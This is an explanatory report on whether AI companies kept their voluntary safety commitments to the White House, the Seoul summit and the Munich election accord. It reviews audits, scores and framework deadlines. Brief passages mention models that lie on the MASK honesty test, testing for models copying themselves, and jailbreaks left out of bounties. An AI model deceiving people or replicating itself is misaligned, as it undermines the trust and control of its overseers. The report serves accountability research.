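# Voluntary safety commitments in AI and other dual-use industries, and whether they were kept

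## What a voluntary commitment is and how one can be enforced

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to do something that no law requires of it at the time. Chemical manufacturers have made such promises about pollution, and Wall Street firms about how they sell derivatives. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have promised to test those models for dangerous abilities, publish the results, protect the models from theft and, in extreme cases, hold a model back. Their technology is dual-use, meaning that it has ordinary uses but can also be used to cause serious harm. Governments asked for these promises while they were still deciding what to put into law.

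### Three families of AI promises

The White House obtained one set of promises in 2023 and 2024, and the British and South Korean governments obtained another at a summit in Seoul. Alongside these, companies have written frontier safety frameworks, which are published documents on how a company will test for and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Each company has its own name for its framework; Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. In order of date:

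- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agree to the White House commitments, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023).
- September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI join them, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) set out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* In the same month Anthropic publishes the first frontier safety framework.
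- May 2024: Sixteen companies, among them Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. They promise to publish frameworks before a summit in France early the next year, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).
- July 2024: Apple becomes the sixteenth signatory of the White House commitments. (A signatory is a company that has put its name to a shared set of commitments.)
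- December 2025: METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts twelve companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By then four more companies had joined the Seoul signatories.

The companies helped draft even the promises that governments announced. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance regimes, describes the White House text as the product of talks between officials and executives, without public deliberation. It adds that AI laboratories define the risks their commitments address, choose the criteria for success, and revise the commitments on their own authority.

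Companies that make synthetic DNA to order have promised to compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins and to check who is buying. These promises are in voluntary codes that date from 2009. Someone new to both fields might compare these codes with AI companies' commitments because both industries sell dual-use products, careful suppliers in both can lose business to careless ones, and the DNA codes have had fourteen more years to succeed or fail.

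### When keeping a promise pays

A company that breaks a pledge of this kind will ordinarily face no fine. It may still lose customers, staff or political goodwill if someone finds out. A simple model puts these considerations together. A company keeps a promise when

C ≤ p × L + B

Here C is the cost of keeping the promise, p is the chance that someone detects a breach, L is the loss that follows detection, and B is the benefit the company gets from keeping the promise, whether or not anyone is watching.

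The numbers in this example are invented. A company has promised to give outside testers four weeks with every new model before release. The delay costs it $20 million (C). The testers find faults that would have cost $4 million to repair later (B). If the public learned that the company had skipped the tests, it would lose contracts worth $100 million (L). With a 5% chance of detection, the right-hand side comes to $9 million, and the company skips the tests. With a 30% chance, it comes to $34 million, and the company keeps its promise. The two sides break even at a 16% chance. If the chance stayed at 5%, the loss would have to rise to $320 million for them to break even.

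When p is close to zero, the size of L hardly matters and the condition becomes roughly C ≤ B. The company then keeps the promise only if the direct benefit of doing so covers the cost. In the example, it would run the tests only if they cost $4 million or less, however great the scandal if it were caught skipping them.

Some broken AI promises are much easier to detect than others. Anyone can see whether a company published a system card, which reports a model's abilities, tests and known risks, on the day it released the model. Few outsiders can see how well the company guards the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. These sources rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or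 withheld a bad result. Some dangerous systems may also run only inside the company, so outsiders can't learn about them by testing the public product.

A single promise can also become harder to keep over time. A pledge to stop work on a model once it reaches some dangerous level of ability requires almost no sacrifice while every model is far below that level. Keeping it becomes much harder once a model reaches that level, especially if a rival is about to release something similar. Years of keeping the pledge before then are therefore weak evidence about what the company will do when it has to stop work.

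The inequality also leaves out revision, an important option in AI because a company that wrote its own promise can rewrite it. Suppose that openly revising the promise would cost the company in the example $10 million in criticism, while keeping it costs a net $16 million. At a 5% chance of detection, a quiet breach has an expected cost of $5 million and is the cheapest option. At a 30% chance, the expected cost of a breach rises to $30 million, but the company still does not run the tests, because it can revise the promise for $10 million. Better detection leads the company to be open about not running the tests, but does not get it to run them. To get the tests run, outsiders would also have to raise the cost of revision above $16 million.

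Nobody has measured p or L for an AI company, and few managers think about their promises this way. Some keep promises because they believe in them, which appears in the model only as a large B. The model is useful for comparing promises because it separates those that outsiders can hold a company to from those that depend on the company's own reasons for keeping them.

### Who can make a breach costly

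Reputation is the most general sanction, but a company gets much of the credit when it makes a promise, and suffers for breaking it only if someone checks later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the frameworks on their written content, warns that public scoring may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for show. Such a score can overrate a company with detailed commitments and poor follow-through, and underrate one with good practices and little documentation. The study gives the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (another name for a system card) after committing in its framework to share evaluation results.

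Employees are better placed than anyone to notice a breach. Anthropic says in its *Transparency Hub* that staff can anonymously report possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. But these reports go to the company first, and outsiders learn of them only if the company or the employee discloses them. Brundage and colleagues suggest bounties for whistleblowers, to give people who know of an omission or deception a reason to come forward.

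Customers and investors can withhold money from a company, but most of what they know about it comes from the company itself. Where buyers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, a careless company can make the same claims for less money, and the market rewards companies for claiming to be careful, whether or not they are. Brundage and colleagues argue that credible audits would correct this, but doubt that markets would be enough. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., put little weight on selling to businesses or on releasing products at all. Others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners, and it is unclear how much buyers and shareholders can discipline companies in an industry whose profits may be years away.

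Insurers could in principle charge careless companies more, but according to the same authors, some have begun to exclude AI harms from their policies because the risks are new, possibly catastrophic and hard to price. They expect insurance to work best for the operational risks of using AI systems, and less well for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Frontier safety frameworks mainly address those development risks, so insurers look like weak enforcers of the frameworks' promises.

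A funder or a public buyer can make a promise a condition of payment. A funder of biology research can require its grantees to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits before buying AI services for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. This works on companies that want the money, but Brundage and colleagues concede that not every AI developer sells to governments.

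Peers can also punish one another, for instance through a consortium that admits only companies that follow its code. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, built a mathematical model of this. Two developers race for a prize. At each step they either take safety precautions, which take time and money, or skip them and risk a disaster that destroys their winnings. Suppose skipping precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast. In the model, when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, safe development is better for everyone collectively, but competition favours developers who skip precautions. When the risk is lower, the benefit of speed to society outweighs the risk, and a regulator who punishes all risk-taking does harm.

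Their remedy is a pledge that each developer may sign or refuse. A developer that refuses can take risks freely, but one that signs and then cheats is slowed by a penalty from either the other signatory or an outside institution. In the model, this arrangement leads to socially beneficial outcomes in every short race considered, and regulators don't have to estimate the risk in advance. But a developer in the model punishes after seeing what the other did in an earlier round, so breaches are assumed to be visible and p is effectively 1. Punishing a peer also slows the punisher, which tempts signatories to keep their own word and leave the punishing to others. The model includes this strategy, called second-order free-riding.

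Finally, the threat of regulation can enforce a commitment, and there are data on this threat from older industries. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) argues that firms restrain themselves to keep the public from organising for a stricter law. In its model, firms choose how much pollution to cut, and consumers then decide whether lobbying for a law is worth the trouble, which it isn't if firms have cut enough. The paper tests this idea on US releases of seventeen toxic chemicals that were unregulated at the time. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, and they were lower in states where conservation groups had more members per head, the paper's measure of the threat. The public could see figures for toxic releases because the federal government had required their disclosure since 1987. There was no equivalent for AI companies' safety practices when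 the White House pledge began.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied whether American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, which fits the model above. They were also more likely to follow through when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions, which is in slight tension with Maxwell and colleagues. One possible explanation is that the general prospect of a law prompts a whole industry to act, while a firm that makes a promise under direct threat from a regulator often does so to placate the regulator. Facilities with poor compliance records, which most needed to improve, were significantly less likely to keep their word.

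The AI pledges of 2023 were explicitly tied to the prospect of law. In *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies said they intended to honour them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. If the pledges got their strength from expected legislation, they would weaken whenever that legislation became less likely, even if their wording stayed the same.

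### Six verdicts on a promise

A company can keep a promise or break it, but some outcomes are harder to classify. The distinctions below depend on what the company did, when, and what outsiders can establish.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Kept | Public evidence shows that the company did what the words required, on time, in every case that had fallen due. |
| Partly kept | The company did some of what it promised, did it late, or did it for some models and not for others. |
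| Revised openly | The company published a changed promise and announced the change before the old promise fell due. |
| Dropped without announcement | The promise disappeared from the company's current documents before it fell due, and the company gave no notice. |
| Broken | The promise was in force and had fallen due, and the company acted against it or did nothing. |
| Cannot be checked from outside | The public evidence does not settle whether the company did what it promised. |

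A company that misses a deadline and then removes it from its policy has broken the promise, even if it announces the edit. "Revised openly" does not mean that the new promise is better or worse than the old one; a revision may tighten a vague rule or remove a burdensome one.

The last verdict needs particular care because a lack of published evidence is easy to mistake for failure. When Wang and colleagues scored the White House signatories, they gave a company 1 point on an item if they found enough documentation from the company itself, and 0 otherwise. A zero can therefore mean that the company did nothing, or that it did the work and published nothing about it. They point out that only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish this information, and that a company may have security reasons for not describing how it protects its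 model weights. Even so, a company cannot expect a verdict of "kept" if it does not publish its evidence.

### Why a kept promise may have changed nothing

The additional effect of a commitment is the part of a company's conduct that would not have happened without it. A commitment can be kept without having any additional effect. In the model, a company whose benefit from testing already exceeds the cost will test its products whether or not it has promised to, so it can sign a pledge to test them and keep it without changing what it does. Keeping an easy promise is therefore weaker evidence that the promise changed the company's conduct than keeping a hard one. A commitment that is only partly kept can still have an additional effect, since a company that does half of what it promised might otherwise have done none of it.

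Research on pollution shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a voluntary programme. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme invited companies to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals voluntarily. Innes and Sam's *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (2008) recounts that a 1999 evaluation credited the programme with significant reductions. It also reports that Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that the effect disappears after adjusting for changes over time that affect all firms alike. Companies that joined did pollute less, but researchers disagreed about how much of the reduction the programme had caused.

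Those researchers could compare many firms, but AI has few frontier developers. Most of the leading American ones signed the White House commitments within a few weeks of each other, and the technology was changing fast, which leaves almost no comparison group. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report, for example six months after signing, on what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether signing changed their behavior. That would help, though it is hard to check a company's account of what it would otherwise have done.

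A pledge could also have a negative effect if it persuades legislators or the public that no law is necessary. Maxwell and colleagues found that, under certain conditions, both firms and consumers gain when voluntary restraint prevents a political fight. This result depends on the restraint being binding, for instance because the firm has built a cleaner process into its plant. By contrast, an AI company can edit its own frontier safety framework, and METR's index of *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023.

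## The White House commitments of 2023 and the problem of vague wording

All sixteen signatories of the White House commitments made essentially the same eight promises, in a three-page document. The table puts them in plain words. Its last column shows the companies' average score for each promise when Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that they had kept it.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
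|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangers, such as help with weapons or hacking | 35% |
| 2. Information sharing | Work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| 3. Model weight security | Limit who can reach the weights, watch for insider threats and store the weights securely | 17% or 23% |
| 4. Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses | 34% |
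| 5. Content provenance | Develop watermarks or similar tools so that people can recognise AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish what models can and cannot do, their suitable uses and the results of safety tests | 64% |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Study risks such as bias, advance privacy and protect children | 55% |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Support AI work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and teach people about AI | 35% |

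The promises that mention particular models leave many others out. In July 2023 the White House and the first seven companies limited them to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. A company could therefore build its best model yet and not have to red-team it, provided it was weaker than GPT-4. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the scope to any model more powerful than the best one the signatory itself had produced. This covers companies behind the frontier, but still leaves out a cheaper model that is weaker than its maker's best and strong enough to be dangerous.

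Neither version makes clear what "current" means. If it refers to the frontier in July 2023, the promises cover nearly every serious model released since. If it refers to the frontier at the time of each release, they cover only models that beat everything already on the market. Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, when stronger models were already available, so on the second reading the July text did not require Meta to red-team it.

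### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions ("indicators"), each built on a phrase copied from the text. Public reporting became seven questions and third-party reporting only two. With 16 companies, this made 480 judgements. For each one, they looked through documents the company had published by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, model cards, blog posts and policies, and used an AI search engine to find more. They ignored press reports and leaks so that companies controlled their own scores. Where a question concerned a particular model, they judged the company on its flagship model.

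Two of the authors scored every question separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time. They name ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements, along with uneven detail in the companies' documents. The two scorers settled the 117 disagreements by discussion.

No company got full marks. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, and Apple last with four.

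| Signed | Scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The overall average differs between versions of the paper by Wang and colleagues. It is 52% in the abstract on the proceedings' website, 54% in the published paper's abstract, and 53.3% in the published paper's results. The 53.3% figure is the most reliable because it matches the 256 points awarded. The published paper also lists Palantir and Scale AI at 37% each, but its averages can be reproduced only with the 47% and 40% in the longer version's table of scores.

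The authors doubt that the first seven companies did better merely because they signed two months earlier, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. They think the first group's ordinary business was closer to what the commitments described. If so, part of the difference existed before anyone signed, and the high scores are weak evidence that signing changed what the companies did.

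The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, scored 74% on average, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, because Forum membership counted as evidence of sharing information about risks and was enough to earn two of the 30 points.

### A bounty promise read strictly and loosely

A bug bounty is a payment to outsiders who report flaws. In the fourth commitment, companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses in their models, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Wang and colleagues turned this sentence into two questions, asking whether the company had set up a bounty for its AI system and whether it had extended an existing bounty to cover AI.

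Google already ran a rewards programme for security flaws and had extended it to attacks specific to generative AI. It got the second point but not the first, for a score of 50%. But the commitment joins the two measures with "or", and Google had taken one of them. Seven other companies had also taken at least one. If either measure had earned full marks, the average score for this commitment would have been 50% instead of 34%.

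Others found the same promise too easy to keep. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman observed that even a bounty excluding many problems with models "arguably complies". Google, Microsoft and Meta all had bounties that met the wording but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. A company could therefore claim to have kept the promise while paying for reports of ordinary security holes in its chatbot but not for a prompt that makes the chatbot help with a weapon.

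The two reviews also reached opposite conclusions about OpenAI. Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models, and counted this as a failure. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points, citing a 2023 document as evidence that the company had extended the bounty to such problems.

Disclosure alone would not settle these disputes, because the companies' bounty rules were already public. In the inequality C ≤ p × L + B, the chance of detection p therefore depends on how the promise is worded as well as on how visible the company's conduct is. Anyone who wants to impose the loss L must first persuade others that the company broke its promise. A vague promise gives the company a plausible defence, so p stays low even when everyone can see what it did.

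Other phrases are even vaguer. Companies promised to "work toward" sharing information, which they could do for years without sharing any. They also committed "generally" to protecting children. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for helpful steps even when they also did things that worked against a commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, though Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They were strict about the phrase "empowering trust and safety teams". OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee but got no point because its documents did not mention a trust and safety team.

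### How close a zero comes to a broken promise

Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish evidence, so how much a zero counts against a company depends on the commitment.

Vague wording matters least for model weight security, the commitment with the lowest score. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI got two of the three points, and Amazon and Google got one. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats. The other eleven companies got no points, which brings the average to the 17% reported in the paper's abstract. Since secrecy about security can be justified, the fair verdict in most of these cases is that outsiders cannot check whether the commitment was kept.

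The commitment also made little sense for companies that mostly do not develop models. In the longer version of their paper, Wang and colleagues give Palantir full marks on weight security because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. Palantir may therefore have had no weights to secure, but its score raises the average to 23%. Ten companies remain at zero.

The same rule raised the average score for content provenance to 92%. Half of the signatories got full marks because their flagship models did not produce audio or images. The others averaged 84%, still the highest for any commitment. Leaving out the questions that did not apply would have lowered the overall average from 53% to about 50%.

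Some companies scored zero for things that no company had promised to do. One question on information sharing is based on a sentence saying that an industry forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new risks. Nine companies scored zero on that question, although the sentence only describes what a forum might do. All sixteen got a point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but the study found no clear sign that members used the consortium to share sensitive information about risks.

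Under the public reporting commitment, the companies agreed to publish the results of adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, where they had used such tests to judge whether a model was fit for release. Amazon, Google and Meta described tests of this kind for their flagship models but did not publish the results. If those models were within scope, the three companies broke this part of the commitment. This is least certain for Meta, whose flagship, Llama 3.3, may have been out of scope. The companies did publish much of the other information they had promised, so the commitment as a whole was partly kept.

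Even this commitment could be read in more than one way. Companies had promised to publish their safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities where disclosure was responsible. Wang and colleagues gave no point unless the published evaluations covered severe risks, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia scored zero because their published evaluations included no results on those weapons, though a more lenient scorer could have given all three the point.

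The method can also give a company too much credit. OpenAI got all three points for red-teaming, two for tests described in the system card for its o1 model and one for launching a network of outside experts. But Transformer's article recounts a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into a single week. An OpenAI whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch, and said, "We basically failed at the process." The audit excluded such evidence, but including it would not have settled whether OpenAI kept the commitment, because the commitment sets no minimum amount of testing.

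Reviewers agreed much more easily where the text was specific. The red-teaming commitment lists a model's capacity to copy itself among the dangers that companies must give significant attention to. Transformer reported in 2024 that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying. Wang and colleagues later found no evidence of self-copying tests at either company, and gave only Anthropic and OpenAI full marks for covering the listed risks.

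For the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, all except Inflection replied, and Heikkilä found more progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research than on sharing information, rewarding outside reports and reporting to the public. The later audit's findings were largely the same. These were early assessments, but the weak areas were much the same at the end of 2024.

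### Writing a promise that outsiders can check

Wang and colleagues anticipate the objection that they penalise companies for silence. They reply that it is reasonable to judge the companies on what they disclose, because the companies made these commitments publicly to a government and have spoken in favour of transparency. They add that at least one company had satisfied each of the questions on weight security, so others could probably disclose as much without helping anyone steal their weights.

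This is a good argument for more disclosure, but a score of zero is still not proof of a breach, and the paper does not claim otherwise. Its stronger criticism is of companies that claimed to have kept a commitment without proving it. Meta said it had fulfilled the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, which the paper counted only as public reporting. Salesforce cited a bug bounty that did not clearly cover its AI systems.

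They make three recommendations to governments that seek such promises:

- Word each commitment precisely, with a specific goal and a statement of what evidence would show that a company had met it.
- Write commitments for a particular company, or for companies with a particular role in the supply chain.
- Require public evidence of what the company did about each commitment.

The White House commitments of September 2024 on image-based sexual abuse followed some of this advice. They set different duties for Meta and Microsoft because the two companies run different platforms.

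Under the first recommendation, a more precise version of the bounty promise might read: "By 1 January, the company will pay outsiders for reports of jailbreaks in its most capable public model, and each year it will publish the number of reports and the total paid." Anyone could quickly check whether the company had done this, and a company that excluded jailbreaks could not use the wording to claim it had kept its promise. The likely drawback is that fewer companies would sign. Sixteen companies with very different businesses could accept the 2023 text partly because it committed them to little that was definite.

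### The Munich accord on elections

In February 2024 a group of technology companies made another eight promises, this time about deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They announced the accord at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on international security. The companies pledged, among other things, to detect and label such content, educate voters and be open with the public about these efforts. That year the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, called the pledges "entirely unenforceable" and criticised the lack of any way to measure progress. Its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviews 27 signatories, up from the 20 that announced the accord.

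The accord's reviewers relied on what companies chose to report. Senator Mark Warner wrote to the signatories in May 2024 and got some information from 85% of them. That September, companies were offered the chance to publish progress updates on the accord's website, and fewer than half did. The Brennan Center sent its own questions in December, and only twelve companies answered. On average, companies addressed about two-thirds of the eight commitments.

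In the Brennan Center's appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), reviewers rated each commitment as met, partly met or not met, and accepted the companies' claims as true. The ratings depended heavily on how much detail a company put in its answers. On public education, Google got "partly met" for an update that mentioned its support for media literacy in general terms, but "met" for its letter to Warner, which mentioned €25 million of spending and other specific projects.

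This method was better than Wang and colleagues' in two respects. The reviewers marked a commitment "not applicable" where it did not fit a company's business, as with Arm, which designs processors and has no social network to moderate. They also judged companies more strictly where the accord used binding language than where it gave examples of what a company "might" do.

A missing report was also more serious here, because openness with the public was itself one of the pledges. About two-thirds of the "not met" ratings were given because a company submitted no report. These companies may have worked hard on detecting deepfakes, but they had done little to show the public what they were doing.

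Another advantage of the accord was that it applied to the elections of a single year, whereas the White House commitments never reached an end date. Once that year was over, outsiders could ask what the companies had done in the period when they had promised to act. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, also criticised the accord's lack of concrete benchmarks, but noted in early 2025 that its time frame had ended.

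### After the change of administration

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The companies had made their commitments before that order, and Wang and colleagues report that the commitments "were not undone". They last until regulation replaces them, with no end date and no indication of whether a state law would count. But the Biden administration, which had said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, was no longer in office.

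Some companies were still describing their conduct in January 2025. The Brennan Center had asked signatories about the White House commitments as well as the Munich accord. In a reply dated 28 January 2025, Amazon's Ellen Schrantz (2025) described red-teaming, industry partnerships and watermarks in general terms, without going through the eight commitments one by one. Google's reply, dated three days before the inauguration and released together with Schrantz's, addressed them in order. On weight security, Google said that it trains and stores its models within its own infrastructure, where it can apply its security framework. It did not say who could reach the weights, or whether it had a programme to detect insider threats. The Brennan Center's published review rated companies only on the Munich accord, so it did not score these answers.

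Anthropic had gone further than most. Wang and colleagues praised a page on its website that listed all its voluntary commitments and matched them to what the company had done. A version updated on 23 July 2026 still labels each practice with the pledges it relates to. The labels cover the Seoul commitments, a G7 code of conduct, the Munich accord and the later White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse, but not the White House commitments of 2023.

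Anthropic still describes red-teaming, bug bounties and system cards on that page, so the missing label does not mean it has stopped doing what it promised. The omission also does not justify a verdict of "dropped without announcement", since Anthropic has not withdrawn the promises and may think the newer pledges cover them. There is no clear public evidence that any of the sixteen signatories still reports its conduct against the 2023 text.

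## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and the deadline for safety frameworks

Sixteen companies accepted the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. Unlike the White House commitments, these came with a deadline. Every signatory had to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

### What the companies signed

The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, contains eight numbered undertakings. The most important ones required each company to:

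- set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it chose them
- describe how it would keep risks below those thresholds, including how it would protect unreleased model weights
- set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if nothing could bring the risk back down
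- tell the public how it was carrying this out, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

Most companies express these limits as capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. One Anthropic threshold, quoted by METR, covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

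The Seoul text is tighter than the White House text. A note adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. The signatories reaffirmed the White House promises almost item by item, so companies such as Naver of South Korea and Mistral of France made those promises for the first time.

Other passages loosen the pledge. It covers only "frontier AI", meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that trails the leaders can argue that it has nothing to test. Companies may also let their approach to any of the eight undertakings "evolve", arguably including the promise not to develop or deploy, if they announce the change publicly and give their reasons. By June 2026, according to the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges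 to pause. A company that publicly explained such a change could still claim to have kept its Seoul commitments.

### Who published a framework

Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, bringing the number of signatories to twenty. They were Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025).

| What the signatory published | Companies | Verdict on the promise to publish |
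|---|---|---|
| A framework before 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, OpenAI | Kept |
| A framework in early 2025, by March at the latest | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia | Kept, or late by a few weeks at most |
| A draft in February 2025 and a fuller version in August | xAI | Partly kept |
| A document of another kind | IBM, Samsung | Partly kept |
| Nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | Broken |

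The counts of twelve published frameworks and six missing ones come from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, as of December 2025. All twelve were already out when METR (2025) compared them in March, though xAI's was marked as a draft. None of the six companies without a framework published one in the following nine months.

IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI. The Seoul text asked for a framework "focused on severe risks", and IBM's document does not have that focus. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty signatories as failing to honour the pledge, which matches METR's six plus IBM and Samsung. METR is more lenient in a footnote to its comparison, calling the IBM and Samsung documents "similar" to the other frameworks.

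Every signatory had to publish a safety framework, with no exemption for smaller developers, though some of those that did not might say they build nothing at the frontier. Magic's policy shows how such a company could comply. It describes the dangers Magic would watch for and commits the company to developing detailed tests before it deploys frontier coding models.

Little had changed by mid-2026. In its index, which covers seven of the signatories and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai). An earlier table from the institute, *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), had listed Z.ai's framework as published, but METR's list and the newer index both contradict that entry, so it was probably a mistake. METR's December 2025 count is the latest available for 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax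 and the Technology Innovation Institute.

New legal duties seem to have led companies that had already published frameworks to expand them, but not to have led the other companies to publish any. The institute's reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller versions as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to show their frameworks to the EU's AI Office but to publish only a summary, and only in some circumstances. Mistral may therefore have a framework that only regulators can read, which would not satisfy the Seoul pledge to publish one.

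None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework, although Chinese developers were hardly strangers to the idea. A domestic set of commitments from December 2024 uses language similar to the Seoul text, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which never signed in Seoul, published a detailed framework in 2025 together with the consultancy Concordia AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

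The deadline changed little for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had frameworks before they signed the pledge. But more than half of the twelve frameworks date from 2025, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes, and these appeared within about three months, around the deadline the companies had accepted. Companies were also preparing for European rules that would require similar documents, which may partly explain why so many appeared then. Even so, the timing is better evidence that a pledge changed conduct than anything in the record of the White House commitments.

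### xAI's draft and its second deadline

xAI met the Paris deadline with an eight-page draft. Brittney Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article about the findings of the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes the draft as largely placeholders. xAI then gave itself until 10 May 2025 to publish a final version. It missed that date too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported four days later, crediting the Midas Project with noticing. The fuller version came out in August, about six months after the Seoul deadline and three months after xAI's own.

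Whether xAI kept its promise in February 2025 depends on what counts as a framework. Its draft qualifies if any document does, but readers could learn little from it about when xAI would hold back a model.

The August version, which xAI published six months later than promised, contained an unusually clear rule. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, the company released Grok Code Fast 1 one week later with a score of 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher responds that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts as an agent, as coding models do.

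### The Midas Project's grades

The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker, already online when the Paris summit opened, was the first outside check of all sixteen original signatories. The Midas Project checked whether each company had published a policy by 10 February 2025 and whether that policy fulfilled every component of the pledge. It also gave each company a letter grade for the quality of its commitments.

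According to a press release of 19 February, carried in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), ten of the sixteen companies failed on at least one component. They included Mistral, which had published nothing, and Meta and xAI, which had each published something. Six companies received an F. The release does not list them, but six of the original signatories had no framework for severe risks: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. If these were the companies that received an F, the other ten had all published at least a draft by 19 February, and four of those ten had left out part of what they promised.

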